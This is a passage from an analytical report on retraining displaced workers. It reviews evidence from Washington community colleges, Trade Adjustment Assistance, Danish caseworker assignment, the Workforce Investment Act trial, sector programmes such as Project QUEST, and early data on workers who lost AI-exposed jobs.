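Retraining can restore only the part of a displaced worker's lost earnings that comes from a lack of skills. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), the economists Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska used the skill requirements in online job advertisements to measure how much technology had changed each occupation. They concluded that technological change accounted for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. Employers had begun to demand new skills in the workers' old occupations, and workers who lacked them moved to occupations where their existing skills were still usable but paid less. This is close to the occupational downgrading that Mei and Rindels describe.

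Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, reached a similar view from US Social Security earnings records that begin in the early 1980s. They measured workers' exposure to new technology by comparing the text of major patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure lowered the average worker's earnings by about 2% over the next five years, and those of the best-paid workers in an occupation by more than 4%. Low-paid workers' earnings fell mainly because they lost their jobs, but job loss explained only a modest part of the fall among the best paid. Kogan and colleagues infer that some of the best-paid workers' expertise had become obsolete.

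The Social Security study found no meaningful difference in losses between workers with and without a four-year degree, whereas in the April study the college-educated were among those who lost about half as much. The results may be compatible, because the Social Security sample includes workers who kept their jobs, and a degree may help mainly with finding a new job.

Lost seniority may explain part of the fall in displaced workers' earnings. In *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed people in Washington State who claimed unemployment benefits in 1991. Four years after losing their jobs, those who had held them for a year and a half to three years earned about 10% less than before, while those who had held them for six years or more earned about 30% less. Long-serving workers may lose more because some of their skills were valuable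 only to their old employer, or because companies fill senior posts from within, so experienced newcomers have to start again near the bottom. Mei attributed the smaller losses of workers with short tenure to transferable skills. If seniority is the reason instead, retraining will help long-serving workers less than Mei's explanation implies.

### Community college courses in Washington State

The most detailed evidence on what displaced workers gain from particular courses also comes from Washington. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2002), in *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers*, linked the state's earnings records for 1987–1995 to community college transcripts. Their sample was about 97,000 people who lost a job they had held for at least three years between 1990 and 1994 and stayed attached to the state's workforce. About 16,000 had earned college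 credits by 1996. Most of the state's unemployed students paid for their own schooling, so these were largely people who had decided for themselves to retrain.

The statistical model divides a worker's earnings in each quarter into several parts:

*earnings = the worker's usual level + the worker's own trend + general economic conditions + the effect of losing the job + the effect of courses*

The usual level accounts for anything about a worker that never changes, such as lasting ability. The individual trend accounts for anything that changes at a steady rate, so if a worker's pay was already falling before the layoff, that decline is not mistaken for evidence that the course didn't work. The effect of job loss can vary with age, sex, education, region, tenure and former industry.

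Jacobson and colleagues then separated the effect of enrolling at all from the effect of each additional credit:

*long-run gain = a + b × credits earned*

In a version of the model without individual trends, *a* was about $285 a quarter for men and *b* was $5.50, so earning a first credit seemed to be worth more than fifty further credits. Contacts made at college might explain some of this, but Jacobson and colleagues thought the figure implausibly large. They attributed most of it to selection, since people who enrol were probably on course to earn more anyway. They based their conclusions on *b*, which compares students who took many courses with students who took few.

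The April study compares people who took part in a programme with people who did not, so its 2-point wage gain may include *a*.

The table gives the estimated long-run effect of a full academic year, or 45 credits, as a share of earnings after the job loss. These estimates come from the version with individual trends.

| Type of course | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All courses | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| Technical courses | 13.6% | 29.3% |
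| Other courses | about 4%, possibly zero | about 4%, possibly zero |

The technical group covers mathematics and science, health professions, trades such as air-conditioner repair, and technical professions such as software development. The other group includes business, sales, less technical vocational courses, humanities, social sciences, basic skills and English as a second language. Technical courses brought a much larger gain, but women earned only about a third of their credits in them, compared with more than half for men.

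Few displaced workers studied for a full year. Those who completed any credits averaged about 30, or two thirds of a year's study, which implies an average earnings gain of roughly 6% for men and 9% for women. For men, the gains levelled off after about 40 credits. Women who completed more than 75 credits, close to the requirement for a two-year degree, earned over $700 a quarter more than women who completed 41 to 75 credits.

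About a third of the gain from technical courses came from higher hourly pay, and the rest came from working more. Higher hourly pay is good evidence that the courses made people more productive. Extra work is weaker evidence of a benefit to the economy, because a retrained worker may get a job that another applicant would otherwise have had.

#### Timing and possible bias

In the quarter after leaving college, men who had earned credits made about $450 less than expected, and women about $330 less. The effect on earnings turned positive after two or three quarters, and a researcher who stopped measuring then would have concluded that the courses did nothing. The earnings records end in 1995, so the "long-run" gain is the level at which earnings seemed to be settling a few years after the course. These data cannot show whether the gain lasted ten years.

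Jacobson and colleagues also tested the model by looking for an "effect" of courses between the job loss and the first day of class, when there could be none. The model partly failed, because workers who would later enrol already earned less than it predicted, and the shortfall grew with the number of credits they would go on to earn. Without individual trends, the shortfall for men was about $225 a quarter, plus $5 for each future technical credit and $8 for each other future credit. Adding the trends reduced most of these gaps but did not close them.

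They argue that this makes their estimates too low, because workers who were doing badly would probably have continued to do badly. That is reasonable if the workers' difficulties were lasting. If the difficulties were temporary, the estimates could instead be too high, because the individual trend would slope down too steeply and an ordinary recovery would look like a benefit of the course.

The estimated return depends on whether the model allows for individual trends. Without them, a year of credits had an estimated return of only about 6% for both men and women. Dynarski, Jacob and Kreisman (2018), in *How important are fixed effects and time trends*, compared models with and without these trends, using data on about 31,000 first-time students at five Michigan community colleges, who were not specifically displaced workers. Including the trends raised the estimated gain from a two-year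 degree from $1,877 to $2,344 a quarter, but lowered the gain from a certificate from $904 to $807. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the qualification, though all the estimated gains were positive.

#### Who enrolled

The 2005 article used a sample of 65,000 displaced workers from the same state, about 15% of whom had completed at least one course. Those who had were better educated than the other displaced workers but had earned about the same before the layoff, which was less than expected for their education. They also tended to come from industries with slower job growth. An analyst who adjusted only for education would compare them with people who had better prospects, and would understate the benefit of the courses.

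Enrolment fell with age. Jacobson and colleagues explain this with a simple investment rule, under which retraining pays if

*δ × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^N] / r − C > 0*

Here δ is the yearly gain in pay, N the number of working years left, r the interest rate and C the cost, including pay lost while studying. Suppose a course costs $10,000 and raises pay by $2,000 a year, and the interest rate is 2%. A 30-year-old with 35 working years left gains about $40,000 after costs. A 50-year-old with 15 years left gains only $15,700 and would need a raise of about $3,900 a year to match the younger worker. In Washington, men aged 25 to 29 were about 10 percentage points more likely to enrol than men aged 45 to 49, after adjustment for education, former industry and earlier pay.

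Older workers who enrol in retraining despite having fewer years to benefit from it are probably those who expect the largest gains. Estimates based on their results may therefore not show how much retraining would help the many who did not enrol.

*Helping Dislocated Auto-Workers* (Jacobson, 2009) put enrolment among the state's displaced workers lower, at about 10%. About half of those who enrolled completed no courses, and only about a tenth completed a substantial number of the courses with high returns. Workers often dropped out when their unemployment benefits ran out.

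### The examiner method

The Washington estimates assume that the earnings records, however detailed, capture every relevant difference between people who took many courses and people who took few. The examiner method relies instead on chance, and works wherever officials receive similar cases more or less at random and use their judgement to decide them.

Suppose that a lenient official approves 70% of applicants for retraining aid and a strict one approves 40%. Each handles 1,000 similar workers. Five years later, the lenient official's workers earn $25,800 on average and the strict official's earn $24,000. Chance decided which official each worker got, so the two groups should have earned the same without the aid. The only relevant difference is that the lenient official approved 300 more people. The effect of approval is then:

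*difference in average earnings ÷ difference in approval rate = $1,800 ÷ 0.30 = $6,000*

The comparison includes everyone whose case the official handled, approved or not. Comparing approved workers with rejected ones would bring selection bias straight back.

With hundreds of officials, a researcher first measures an official's leniency in each case as the share of other cases the official approved. Excluding the case itself prevents its decision from being used to predict itself. The researcher then estimates how strongly leniency predicts approval, and finally how approval, as predicted by leniency, relates to later earnings.

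Besides chance assignment, the method requires that leniency affect workers only through the decision, so it would fail if lenient officials also gave better career advice. A lenient official must also be at least as likely as a strict one to approve any given case. Even then, the result applies only to borderline cases, since an applicant whom every official would approve provides no evidence about the effect of approval.

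### Trade Adjustment Assistance

In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) applied the method to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports or to production moving abroad. The programme pays for training and extends unemployment benefits for workers who prove they are enrolled. From 2001 to 2016, the median recipient received about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year in extended benefits. The programme therefore directly addresses the problem of students leaving when their benefits run out.

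A group of workers, their employer, their union or a state career centre files a petition, and an investigator at the Department of Labor decides whether trade caused the layoffs. Approval covers everyone laid off from that plant within a set period. Supervisors assign cases mainly by workload, but also consider an investigator's experience with the company or industry. Hyman therefore compared cases within the same narrow industry and adjusted for how far each investigator specialised in it. After these adjustments, workers' earlier pay, education and other characteristics largely did not predict how lenient their investigator was, as one would expect if cases were assigned at random.

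The earnings records covered 24 states and the District of Columbia from 1990 to 2011. The main analysis followed about 177,000 displaced workers aged 22 to 65 who had earned less than $50,000 a year before the layoff. Most had worked at stand-alone manufacturing plants, often in rural areas. A petition's chance of approval rose by about 6 percentage points when its investigator was 10 percentage points more lenient.

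The table gives the estimated effect of approval on annual earnings, in 2010 dollars. Year 0 is the year of the decision. The 95% margins are calculated from Hyman's reported standard errors.

| Year | Effect on annual earnings | 95% margin, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$8,117 | $8,600 |
| 1 | −$2,658 | $8,400 |
| 2 | $6,350 | $9,400 |
| 3 | $9,259 | $11,500 |
| 4 | $8,715 | $9,400 |
| 5 | $7,187 | $7,200 |
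| 6 | $8,375 | $7,400 |
| 7 | $7,948 | $7,600 |
| 8 | $4,845 | $5,500 |
| 9 | $5,013 | $5,400 |
| 10 | $979 | $2,800 |

Workers gave up more than $10,000 while training and then earned several thousand dollars a year more than they otherwise would have. The yearly estimates add up to about $48,000, in line with the $50,000 in cumulative earnings that Hyman reports. The annual gain had nearly disappeared by year ten. A later version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, which the Census Bureau released as a working paper in 2022, gives the same ten-year total and shows the same decline.

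The margins of error are wide and exclude zero only in years 6 and 7. A larger sample of 287,000, which includes people with weaker work histories, gives similar but somewhat more precise results. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Hyman's combined estimate for years 2 to 10 is $10,256 a year, which is higher than the estimate for any single year. The yearly estimates average about $6,500.

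Hyman roughly estimates that about two thirds of the gain came from working more and a third from higher pay, nearly the same split as for the technical courses in Washington. Approved workers worked 0.64 more quarters a year after training. In counties with high unemployment, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

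#### Why the gain faded

Hyman suggests that the programme taught skills that were in demand at the time but soon became obsolete. Approval had no detectable effect on formal education, and 62% of trainees took occupational courses, which were typically shorter than a college degree. The occupations they trained for support this explanation. Between 2001 and 2007, the most common were computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. Several of these were clerical jobs of a kind already in decline because of office technology. Many workers from men's clothing factories trained as sewing-machine operators, which kept them in the industry that had just laid them off.

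Hyman also reports that the gain did not fade in states where training lasted longer, but the figures are less clear-cut. In those states, the yearly gain peaked at about $9,600 in years 6 and 7 and fell to $5,800 by year 9. In states with shorter training, it peaked earlier, at $12,400, and fell to $4,300. The $1,500 difference in year 9 is small compared with the margins of error, and states with longer training may differ in other ways.

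Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 to retrain workers who had lost jobs to technological change. Jacobson and colleagues report that Orley Ashenfelter studied people who trained under the programme in 1964 and found that men's gains from training declined significantly in later years, while women's lasted at least five years. His study did not use random assignment either.

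#### Approval is not the same as training

Approved workers did not have to enrol, and the programme's official evaluation estimated that only 25% to 45% of those offered benefits took them up. Hyman therefore regards the estimates as a lower bound on the effect for participants, because the averages include workers who did not take part.

That argument implies implausibly large effects. If 25% took part, the average gain of $6,500 a year becomes about $26,000 per participant, nearly as much as these workers had earned before the layoff ($26,880). The loss in year 0 would be about $32,000 per participant, more than a typical worker had earned. Either take-up was much higher among these workers, or approval helped in some other way, or the true effects were well below the central estimates. The last explanation is quite likely because the margins of error are wide.

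The method also cannot separate the effect of training from that of the extended benefits that came with it. Hyman credits the training, because approved workers did not seem to put off their job search and many moved to new industries and places. But the benefits can also pay for a move or let someone wait for a better job, so the estimates are best read as the combined effect of both. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), written with AI in mind, recommends keeping training and extended benefits together.

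Finally, the results apply to borderline petitions. Where imports had clearly closed a plant, every investigator would have approved the petition, so the workers hit hardest by trade have little effect on the estimate. Hyman found no significant differences between industries that were more and less open to trade, which reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

### The official evaluation

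The Department of Labor's own evaluation was much less favourable. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, compared participants with unemployment benefit claimants who did not use the programme, matching the two groups on recorded characteristics. Hyman quotes their conclusion that effects on "engagement in any productive activity were small".

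Some of the disagreement comes from the business cycle. The evaluation sampled manufacturing workers laid off in 2005 and 2006. The comparison group could look for work immediately, while the economy was still fairly strong, whereas participants could spend two or three years in training and finish during the Great Recession. This timing hurt participants, but it also makes the results a poor guide to what the same training would do in ordinary times.

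Schochet and colleagues also tracked workers for only four years. In Hyman's estimates, early losses cancel most of the early gains, leaving an approved worker only about $4,800 ahead by the end of the fourth year, a tenth of the eventual total. A four-year study would therefore have found little even if Hyman's figures were exactly right.

Selection bias probably explains part of the gap too. When Hyman used an ordinary statistical comparison of approved and rejected workers, approval seemed to reduce earnings by $964 a year. The examiner method showed a large gain from the same data. Approved workers came from plants hurt by foreign competition, and their skills may have been harder to use elsewhere. The official evaluation matched participants to other workers on recorded characteristics, which may have missed a similar disadvantage, as Schochet and colleagues acknowledged.

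Hyman's study deals better with selection and has a longer follow-up, but the official evaluation has the advantage of measuring the effect on people who took part. It also shows that the timing of a course can eliminate its benefit for years.

### Danish jobseekers and their caseworkers

Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Mette Rasmussen applied the examiner method to Danish administrative records in *What Works for the Unemployed?* (2023). Danish jobseekers get a caseworker more or less by chance, and caseworkers differ in how often they send similar people to classroom training. The caseworker's decision therefore concerns training alone, not training combined with extra benefits.

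Assignment to classroom training raised employment two years after the job loss by 25% in relative terms, which would be a rise from 60% to 75%, for example. An ordinary comparison of trained and untrained workers made training look less effective, because caseworkers tended to send people whose prospects were poorer in ways the records did not capture.

Compulsory programmes can also raise employment through a threat effect, in which people take a job quickly to avoid the course. Humlum and colleagues found that the gains came from people who completed the training, which helped them change occupation. Jobseekers whose work was exposed to offshoring lost more from unemployment but also gained more from the courses. This result comes closest to the April study's account, in which retraining works by moving people out of a declining line of work.

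The main weakness is that caseworkers who favour training may also give better advice or apply the rules differently, and the estimate would include those effects. Two years is also too short to show whether the gain lasts.

### How the results compare with Goldman Sachs'

All three studies find a benefit, which makes it less likely that the April result is entirely due to selection. They disagree about the direction of the bias. In Denmark and in Trade Adjustment Assistance, where officials chose which workers or plants got help, simple comparisons made the help look less effective than it was. In Washington, workers chose for themselves, and merely enrolling was associated with implausibly high pay. Workers also chose for themselves in the April study, so the Washington result is the closer parallel, and it suggests that the April estimates may be somewhat too high.

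The gains are hard to compare because the April study's wage figure could refer to hourly pay or to total earnings. Among Washington students, the typical man took about 15 technical credits and the typical woman about 10. At the estimated rates, these would raise hourly pay by 1.6% for men and 2.2% for women, close to the April study's 2 percentage points. Total earnings rose by about 6% for men and 9% for women. The two studies therefore agree well only if Mei and Rindels measured hourly wages. Hyman's study found a far larger gain, about a quarter of former earnings in an average year after training, but with a much larger margin of error.

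None of the three studies measures repeat unemployment, so none directly tests the 10-point reduction. The closest figure is for workers approved for Trade Adjustment Assistance, who worked an extra 0.64 quarters per year after approval, or 16% of the year. That figure measures time in work, not the chance of losing a job again.

In Hyman's data, the benefit of retraining peaked in the third year after the decision and then shrank. This challenges the April study's explanation, which implies that the benefit grows over the decade. The difference may arise because many of the workers in that programme trained for jobs that were in decline.

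A fading gain would also change what the April estimate implies about the total benefit, because wage growth over ten years depends only on pay at the start and at the end. In year ten, Hyman's estimated gain was $979, or 3.6% of former earnings, with a margin of error that includes both zero and the April study's 2 points. If the workers in the April study followed the same path, they had received most of the benefit before year ten, and the hypothetical total of $5,500 for a $50,000 job would be too low.

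## Randomised trials of retraining

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which applicants get a place on a course, which removes selection bias. In the earlier example of 900 displaced workers, 400 were highly motivated and had a 30% risk of becoming unemployed again, while the other 500 had a 60% risk. If a lottery divides these people into two equal groups, each will contain about 200 highly motivated workers and 250 others. Without training, about 47% of each group would become unemployed again. If the group with places does better by more than chance would explain, the places caused the difference. The lottery also balances traits that no survey records, such as perseverance.

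### Being offered a course and taking one

Some people who win a place never enrol, and some who lose pay for another course themselves. Researchers avoid selection bias by comparing everyone who won with everyone who lost, as in the examiner studies. This gives the effect of being offered a course, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the difference in enrolment rates between the two groups gives the effect of taking a course.

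Suppose places on a course are offered by lottery, and the course raises the pay of anyone who takes it by $2,000 a year. If every winner enrols and no loser does, winners earn $2,000 more on average. If 50% of winners and 41% of losers enrol, winning raises enrolment by only nine percentage points, and the average gap shrinks to $180. Dividing $180 by 0.09 recovers the $2,000, but it also magnifies the margin of error, from $500 either way on the effect of the offer to about $5,600 on the effect of the course.

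As in the examiner studies, the result also includes the effect of anything else that comes with the offer, such as career advice.

### The Workforce Investment Act experiment

The enrolment rates of 50% and 41% come from a national trial of two US programmes under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998. One served adults in general, and the other served "dislocated" workers, mostly people who had lost a job and were unlikely to return to their old occupation or industry. For Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, researchers chose 28 local areas at random to represent the country. Between November 2011 and April 2013, staff in those areas randomly assigned 35,665 jobseekers to three groups.

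About 88% joined the full-service group, which could use all the programmes' services, including training funding. About 6% joined a staff-help group, which could get one-to-one help, assessments and workshops but no programme funding for training. The remaining 6% could use only the basic services open to everyone. These restrictions lasted 15 months, and people in any group could train at their own expense or with outside funding.

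| | Full service | Staff help | Basic services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in any training within 30 months | 50% | 41% | 34% |
| Completed a course | 39% | 30% | 22% |
| Average hours of training, counting non-trainees as zero | 392 | 302 | 271 |
| Employed in the last quarter of the survey | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Earnings over 30 months (survey) | $39,528 | $43,211 | $36,079 |
| Earnings over 36 months (government records) | $46,509 | $47,960 | $44,664 |

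Comparing the full-service and staff-help groups isolates the effect of access to training money. The full-service group earned $3,684 less than the staff-help group over 30 months according to the survey, and $1,451 less over 36 months according to government records, though chance could explain either difference. Most of the shortfall arose early, when more of the full-service group were in class. In the third year, the full-service group earned $149 more a quarter according to the records, but chance could explain this difference too. By the end, the two groups also had similar employment rates and hourly pay.

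Mathematica concluded that the training had probably not raised earnings in this period but called the evidence inconclusive, because the share of people who trained differed little between the groups. Only 31% of the full-service group used the programmes' money for a course in the first 15 months, and many in the other groups trained without it. In the full-service group, 56% of trainees paid nothing themselves, compared with 45% in the staff-help group. Some of the public money therefore seems to have replaced other funding for courses that people would have taken anyway.

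The trial can rule out little about how training affects earnings. If the $149 gain in the records came entirely from the extra nine trainees in every hundred, each of them earned about $1,700 more per quarter. In the last quarter of the survey, however, the full-service group earned $191 less than the staff-help group, which on the same assumption implies a loss of about $2,100 for each extra trainee. Average earnings were a little over $5,000 a quarter, so training could be an excellent investment or a very bad one.

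Mathematica used a different divisor and estimated that enrolling in programme-funded training could have about three times the effect of having access to it, which is consistent with the 31% who used the money. This estimate is narrower, because some of those people would otherwise have taken another course. The April study compares retraining with no retraining, so the nine-point difference is the more relevant divisor. Dividing by it multiplies both the effect and the error by eleven.

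The results for displaced workers, the group that matters most here, are even less certain. In the full-service group, 54% trained, compared with 43% of the staff-help group, and average quarterly earnings in the records were $5,900 and $5,374 respectively. If the additional training caused that $526 difference, each extra trainee earned about $4,800 more per quarter because of it, nearly as much as these workers earned in total. Chance is a more likely explanation, especially as the survey showed the full-service group slightly behind in the final two quarters. Mathematica also cites two non-randomised studies of the same programme, by Heinrich and colleagues (2008) and Andersson and colleagues (2013). Neither found that training had any effect on displaced workers' earnings two or more years after enrolment, in contrast to the gains at Washington's community colleges.

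The quality of the training may have been part of the problem. Only 41% of full-service trainees who prepared for a specific occupation found work in it, and about one in five left a course before finishing. The most popular courses were in truck driving and health care, including nursing-assistant certificates. Mei and Rindels credit abstract work for the benefit of retraining, and truck driving, at least, is not abstract work. The trial also took place while unemployment was around 8% and the programmes' funding was at its lowest in more than a decade.

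#### Help from staff

One-to-one help from staff produced clearer gains than training money did. The staff-help group earned $7,133 (20%) more than the basic group over 30 months in the survey, and $3,296 (7%) more over 36 months in the records. These gains are surprising because the staff-help group received only 27 more minutes of individual assistance on average, along with more assessments and workshops. The smaller estimate is probably more reliable, since the records cover nearly the whole sample and do not depend on memory. In the records, the gain was negligible from the ninth quarter onwards.

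If retrained workers in the April study also received more advice than others, some of their advantage could have come from the advice. The press reports do not say whether Mei and Rindels could separate the effect of retraining from that of advice.

### Sector programmes

Sector programmes screen applicants, train them for particular occupations in one part of the economy, and work with employers who hire for those jobs. They are a direct response to the weakness seen in the national experiment, where most trainees did not end up working in the occupation they had trained for.

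Trials of these programmes have produced much better results. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2021), Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomised evaluations of programmes for low-wage workers that combined screening, occupational training, "soft skills" such as communication, and practical support. Earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training, and the gains persisted. These gains reflect the whole programme, including screening, support and contacts with employers as well as teaching.

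Katz and colleagues found that the gains came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations, not only from getting more of them into work. They point to two likely reasons. The first is that recognised certificates in skills many firms value are useful to workers and in short supply. Employers tend to provide too little training in such skills because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. The second is that the programmes helped people with unconventional backgrounds overcome barriers to high-wage sectors.

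The first reason supports the April study's explanation that workers benefit by moving into a better kind of job. But it also suggests that the result depends on the course. Neither mechanism will work if a course teaches skills that few employers want or gives no credible proof of them.

Much of this evidence comes from WorkAdvance, which four organisations ran in New York City, Tulsa and northeast Ohio. One of them, Per Scholas, prepares people for information technology jobs. The trial enrolled 2,564 people between June 2011 and June 2013, according to Schaberg and Greenberg's *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (2019). Three years of data showed that the economic effects of sector programmes could last beyond two years and, in some cases, grow. WorkAdvance also kept helping participants after they found a job (NYC Center for Economic Opportunity, *WorkAdvance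 Executive Summary*, 2016), which may partly explain the later gains.

Year Up offers younger people six months of training in information technology or another field in demand, followed by a six-month paid internship, according to Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* Social Programs That Work's *Project QUEST* (2024) reports that a trial of Year Up at several sites found major earnings gains that lasted seven years. The participants were low-income young adults, and an internship that provides a first reference would do less for someone with 20 years of office experience.

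### Project QUEST over fourteen years

The trial of Project QUEST, in San Antonio, Texas, is the only one of these that lasted longer than the ten years covered by the April study. The programme helps low-income adults study full-time at community colleges. It pays for tuition and related costs, requires weekly counselling, provides remedial teaching and helps people find jobs. The trial tested a version that trained participants for health care work, such as nursing or medical records coding. They received support for an average of 23 months, at a cost of about $14,400 each in 2022 dollars.

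CLEAR, the Department of Labor's research clearinghouse, rated the causal evidence from the Project QUEST trial as high in its June 2026 review, *Eleven Year Gains*. Between April 2006 and October 2008, researchers randomly assigned 207 people to the programme and 203 to a control group, whose members could still enrol in college on their own. About 88% of participants were women and 74% were Latino. The table shows later results from Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Project QUEST* (2022), with earnings in 2019 dollars. Arnold Ventures also helped fund the long-term follow-up.

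| | QUEST group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings in year 9 | $34,934 | $29,208 | $5,726 (20%) |
| Earnings in year 11 | $35,500 | $30,884 | $4,616 (15%) |
| Employed at some point in year 11 | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Earned any college credential in 11 years | 40% | 27% | 13 points |
| Earned a degree in 11 years | 19% | 18% | 1 point |

Social Programs That Work reports that the QUEST group earned 15% to 20% more than the control group in years 9 to 14, or about $6,000 a year in 2022 dollars. The gain was statistically significant in year 9 and narrowly missed the usual threshold in year 11. The estimates for years 13 and 14 were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only about 200 people in each group.

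Unless chance inflated the estimate, some of the benefit must have come from something other than credentials, perhaps job placement or a better choice of course. If the entire gain in year 9 had come from the extra 13 people in every 100 who earned a credential, each of them would have gained about $44,000, more than the QUEST group's average earnings.

A rough calculation suggests that much of the earnings gain in year 11 came from more people having jobs. If the averages count people without work as earning nothing, QUEST participants who worked earned about $42,300, only about 1% more than the $41,700 or so earned by working members of the control group. The rest of the 15% gain reflects the larger number of participants in work. This resembles the April study's combination of a modest pay gain and steadier employment, although the average does not show differences in who was working.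 The earnings data come from Texas, so people who moved to another state would presumably count as not working.

#### When the gains appeared

In Project QUEST, the early dip in trainees' earnings, which economists call the lock-in effect, lasted two years. The QUEST group did not earn significantly more than the control group until the fourth year, and the difference was no longer significant in years 7 and 8.

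A meta-analysis by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber is the usual reference for how the effects of training typically change over time. It pools randomised trials with non-randomised studies, so selection bias may affect the pattern it shows. Mathematica cites the 2015 version for the finding that, when training raised the earnings of people like those in the national experiment, the gain typically appeared within three years of enrolment. Mathematica therefore thought later gains in its own trial were unlikely.

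That is a reasonable view of short courses, since full-service trainees who completed one typically did so about eight months after joining the trial. It is less helpful for longer courses, because a QUEST participant who studied for two years had only one year to benefit by the end of the third. A trial that stopped then could have made the programme look like a failure.

Over 14 years, QUEST participants earned an average of $54,000 more than the control group, according to the local news outlet San Antonio Report. Two thirds of that, $36,000, came in years 9 to 14, when they gained $6,000 a year. In Hyman's data on Trade Adjustment Assistance, by contrast, the annual gain had almost disappeared by year ten. The difference supports Hyman's view that the choice of occupation matters, because QUEST participants prepared for a growing sector, while many workers in the trade programme trained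 for clerical jobs.

#### Repeat unemployment

None of these trials reports how many people became unemployed again within ten years. The national experiment's records cover three years, and the WorkAdvance results cover five. Project QUEST followed people for long enough, but its published results give employment and benefit claims year by year and do not show whether the same person lost work, found it and lost it again.

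The ten-point employment difference in year 11 does not confirm the April study's ten-point result, because the two measure different things. In the year 11 figure, people count as not employed only if they had no work at any time that year, whether or not they wanted a job. Someone who was unemployed for ten months and then found work would count as employed.

Benefit claims are a closer measure of unemployment. CLEAR reports that a significantly smaller share of the QUEST group received unemployment benefits in year 3. This is one year out of eleven, and the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so the result could be due to chance. It may also reflect ineligibility, since many participants had recently spent about two years in full-time study, and people with little recent work often do not qualify for benefits. These trials therefore do not directly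 test the April study's main finding on unemployment.

### Screening and experienced office workers

Screening applicants before the lottery, as Project QUEST did, does not bias a trial, because both groups have passed the screening, but the results then describe only the kind of applicant who passes. Suppose a programme accepts one applicant in five and raises the earnings of those it accepts by $5,000 a year. Opening the course to all applicants would produce an average gain of $1,000 if the rejected applicants would gain nothing, but $4,200 if they would gain $4,000 each. The trial cannot show which is true, because the rejected applicants were never offered a place.

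The workers who retrained in the April study had in a sense screened themselves by deciding that a course was worth the time and money. The sector trials are good evidence that a well-designed course can help willing and suitable people, which makes it more plausible that retraining itself helped those workers. The trials are much weaker evidence that the workers who did not enrol would have gained as much.

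San Antonio's experience shows that a successful programme can be hard to extend. In 2022, the city began paying Project QUEST and three other contractors to run Ready to Work, a similar but much larger scheme that covers more occupations. The aim was to place 80% of graduates in full-time jobs paying at least $15 an hour within six months. By October 2024, the six-month rate was 59% overall and about the same for QUEST. The twelve-month rate was 77%. The scheme had no control group, so these figures do not show how much it helped, only that the original programme's methods did not guarantee quick placement on a larger scale.

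Experienced office workers differ from the people in all these trials. QUEST participants were 30 years old on average and had earned $13,323 in the year before they joined. The displaced workers in the national experiment were closer in age to experienced office workers, with more than half aged 43 or over, but about 72% had no education beyond high school. Their last jobs had paid an average of $15.65 an hour, or about $32,500 for a full year. Many laid-off office workers would also gain less from a programme that helps people move into better-paid sectors, because they have already worked in those sectors.

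Age alone may be less of an obstacle to benefiting from retraining than the April study's results for younger workers suggest. QUEST participants who joined between the ages of 35 and 64 earned nearly $139,000 more over 14 years than control group members of the same age, well over twice the average gain for all ages. The whole trial had only 410 people, so this subgroup was small and the exact figure deserves little weight.

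Former pay is a bigger problem, because a long course costs a better-paid worker more. Suppose a bookkeeper who used to earn $50,000 could find a job at $45,000 after six months of searching. A 23-month full-time course would cost the bookkeeper 17 months of that pay, or about $64,000. At QUEST's gain of roughly $6,000 a year, recovering that would take more than ten years. A worker who could expect only $13,323 a year would give up about $19,000 and recover it in just over three years. For the bookkeeper, retraining makes financial sense only if the course is much shorter or leads to a larger rise in pay.

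## Retraining for workers in jobs exposed to AI

Nearly all the evidence on retraining comes from people who lost work before AI could do much of an office job. That evidence applies to workers displaced by AI only if they face similar losses and safer work still exists for them to move into. Mei published the first results on those losses in a note on 29 October 2026.

### Workers who lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025

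Mei found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 searched for work about a month longer than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to still be unemployed after a year. Lichtenberg reports that Mei judged these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies.

The figures come from the Displaced Worker Supplement, a government survey, conducted every two years, of what happened to people who involuntarily lost a job in the previous three years. Mei used answers from more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The latest interviews took place in January 2026, so someone who lost a job in June 2025 had been searching for seven months at most. Of the people who lost jobs in 2025, only those who did so at the very start of the year could have been unemployed for a full year by then. The one-year figure must therefore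 rest on that small group or on a projection from shorter spells of unemployment, so its margin of error is probably wide.

Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work and were less likely to hold a second job alongside the new one.

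Some of the age gap may be unrelated to AI. Among all long-serving displaced workers in the survey, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were back at work by January 2026, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. If Mei compared older workers from exposed jobs with displaced workers of every age, part of the five-week difference reflects the greater difficulty older workers have finding work after losing any kind of job.

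Lichtenberg's summary suggests that the new jobs tended to be exposed to AI too, which would leave these workers at risk of losing their jobs the same way again. A customer service representative who moves to another call centre, for example, still faces that risk. According to Mei and Rindels, retraining helped workers displaced by earlier technologies mainly by moving them out of jobs with this kind of risk.

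The 10-point benefit of retraining in the April study cannot be expected to cancel the harm measured by the 10-point gap in the October note. One reason is that a worker on a long course would still be in class when that gap opens.

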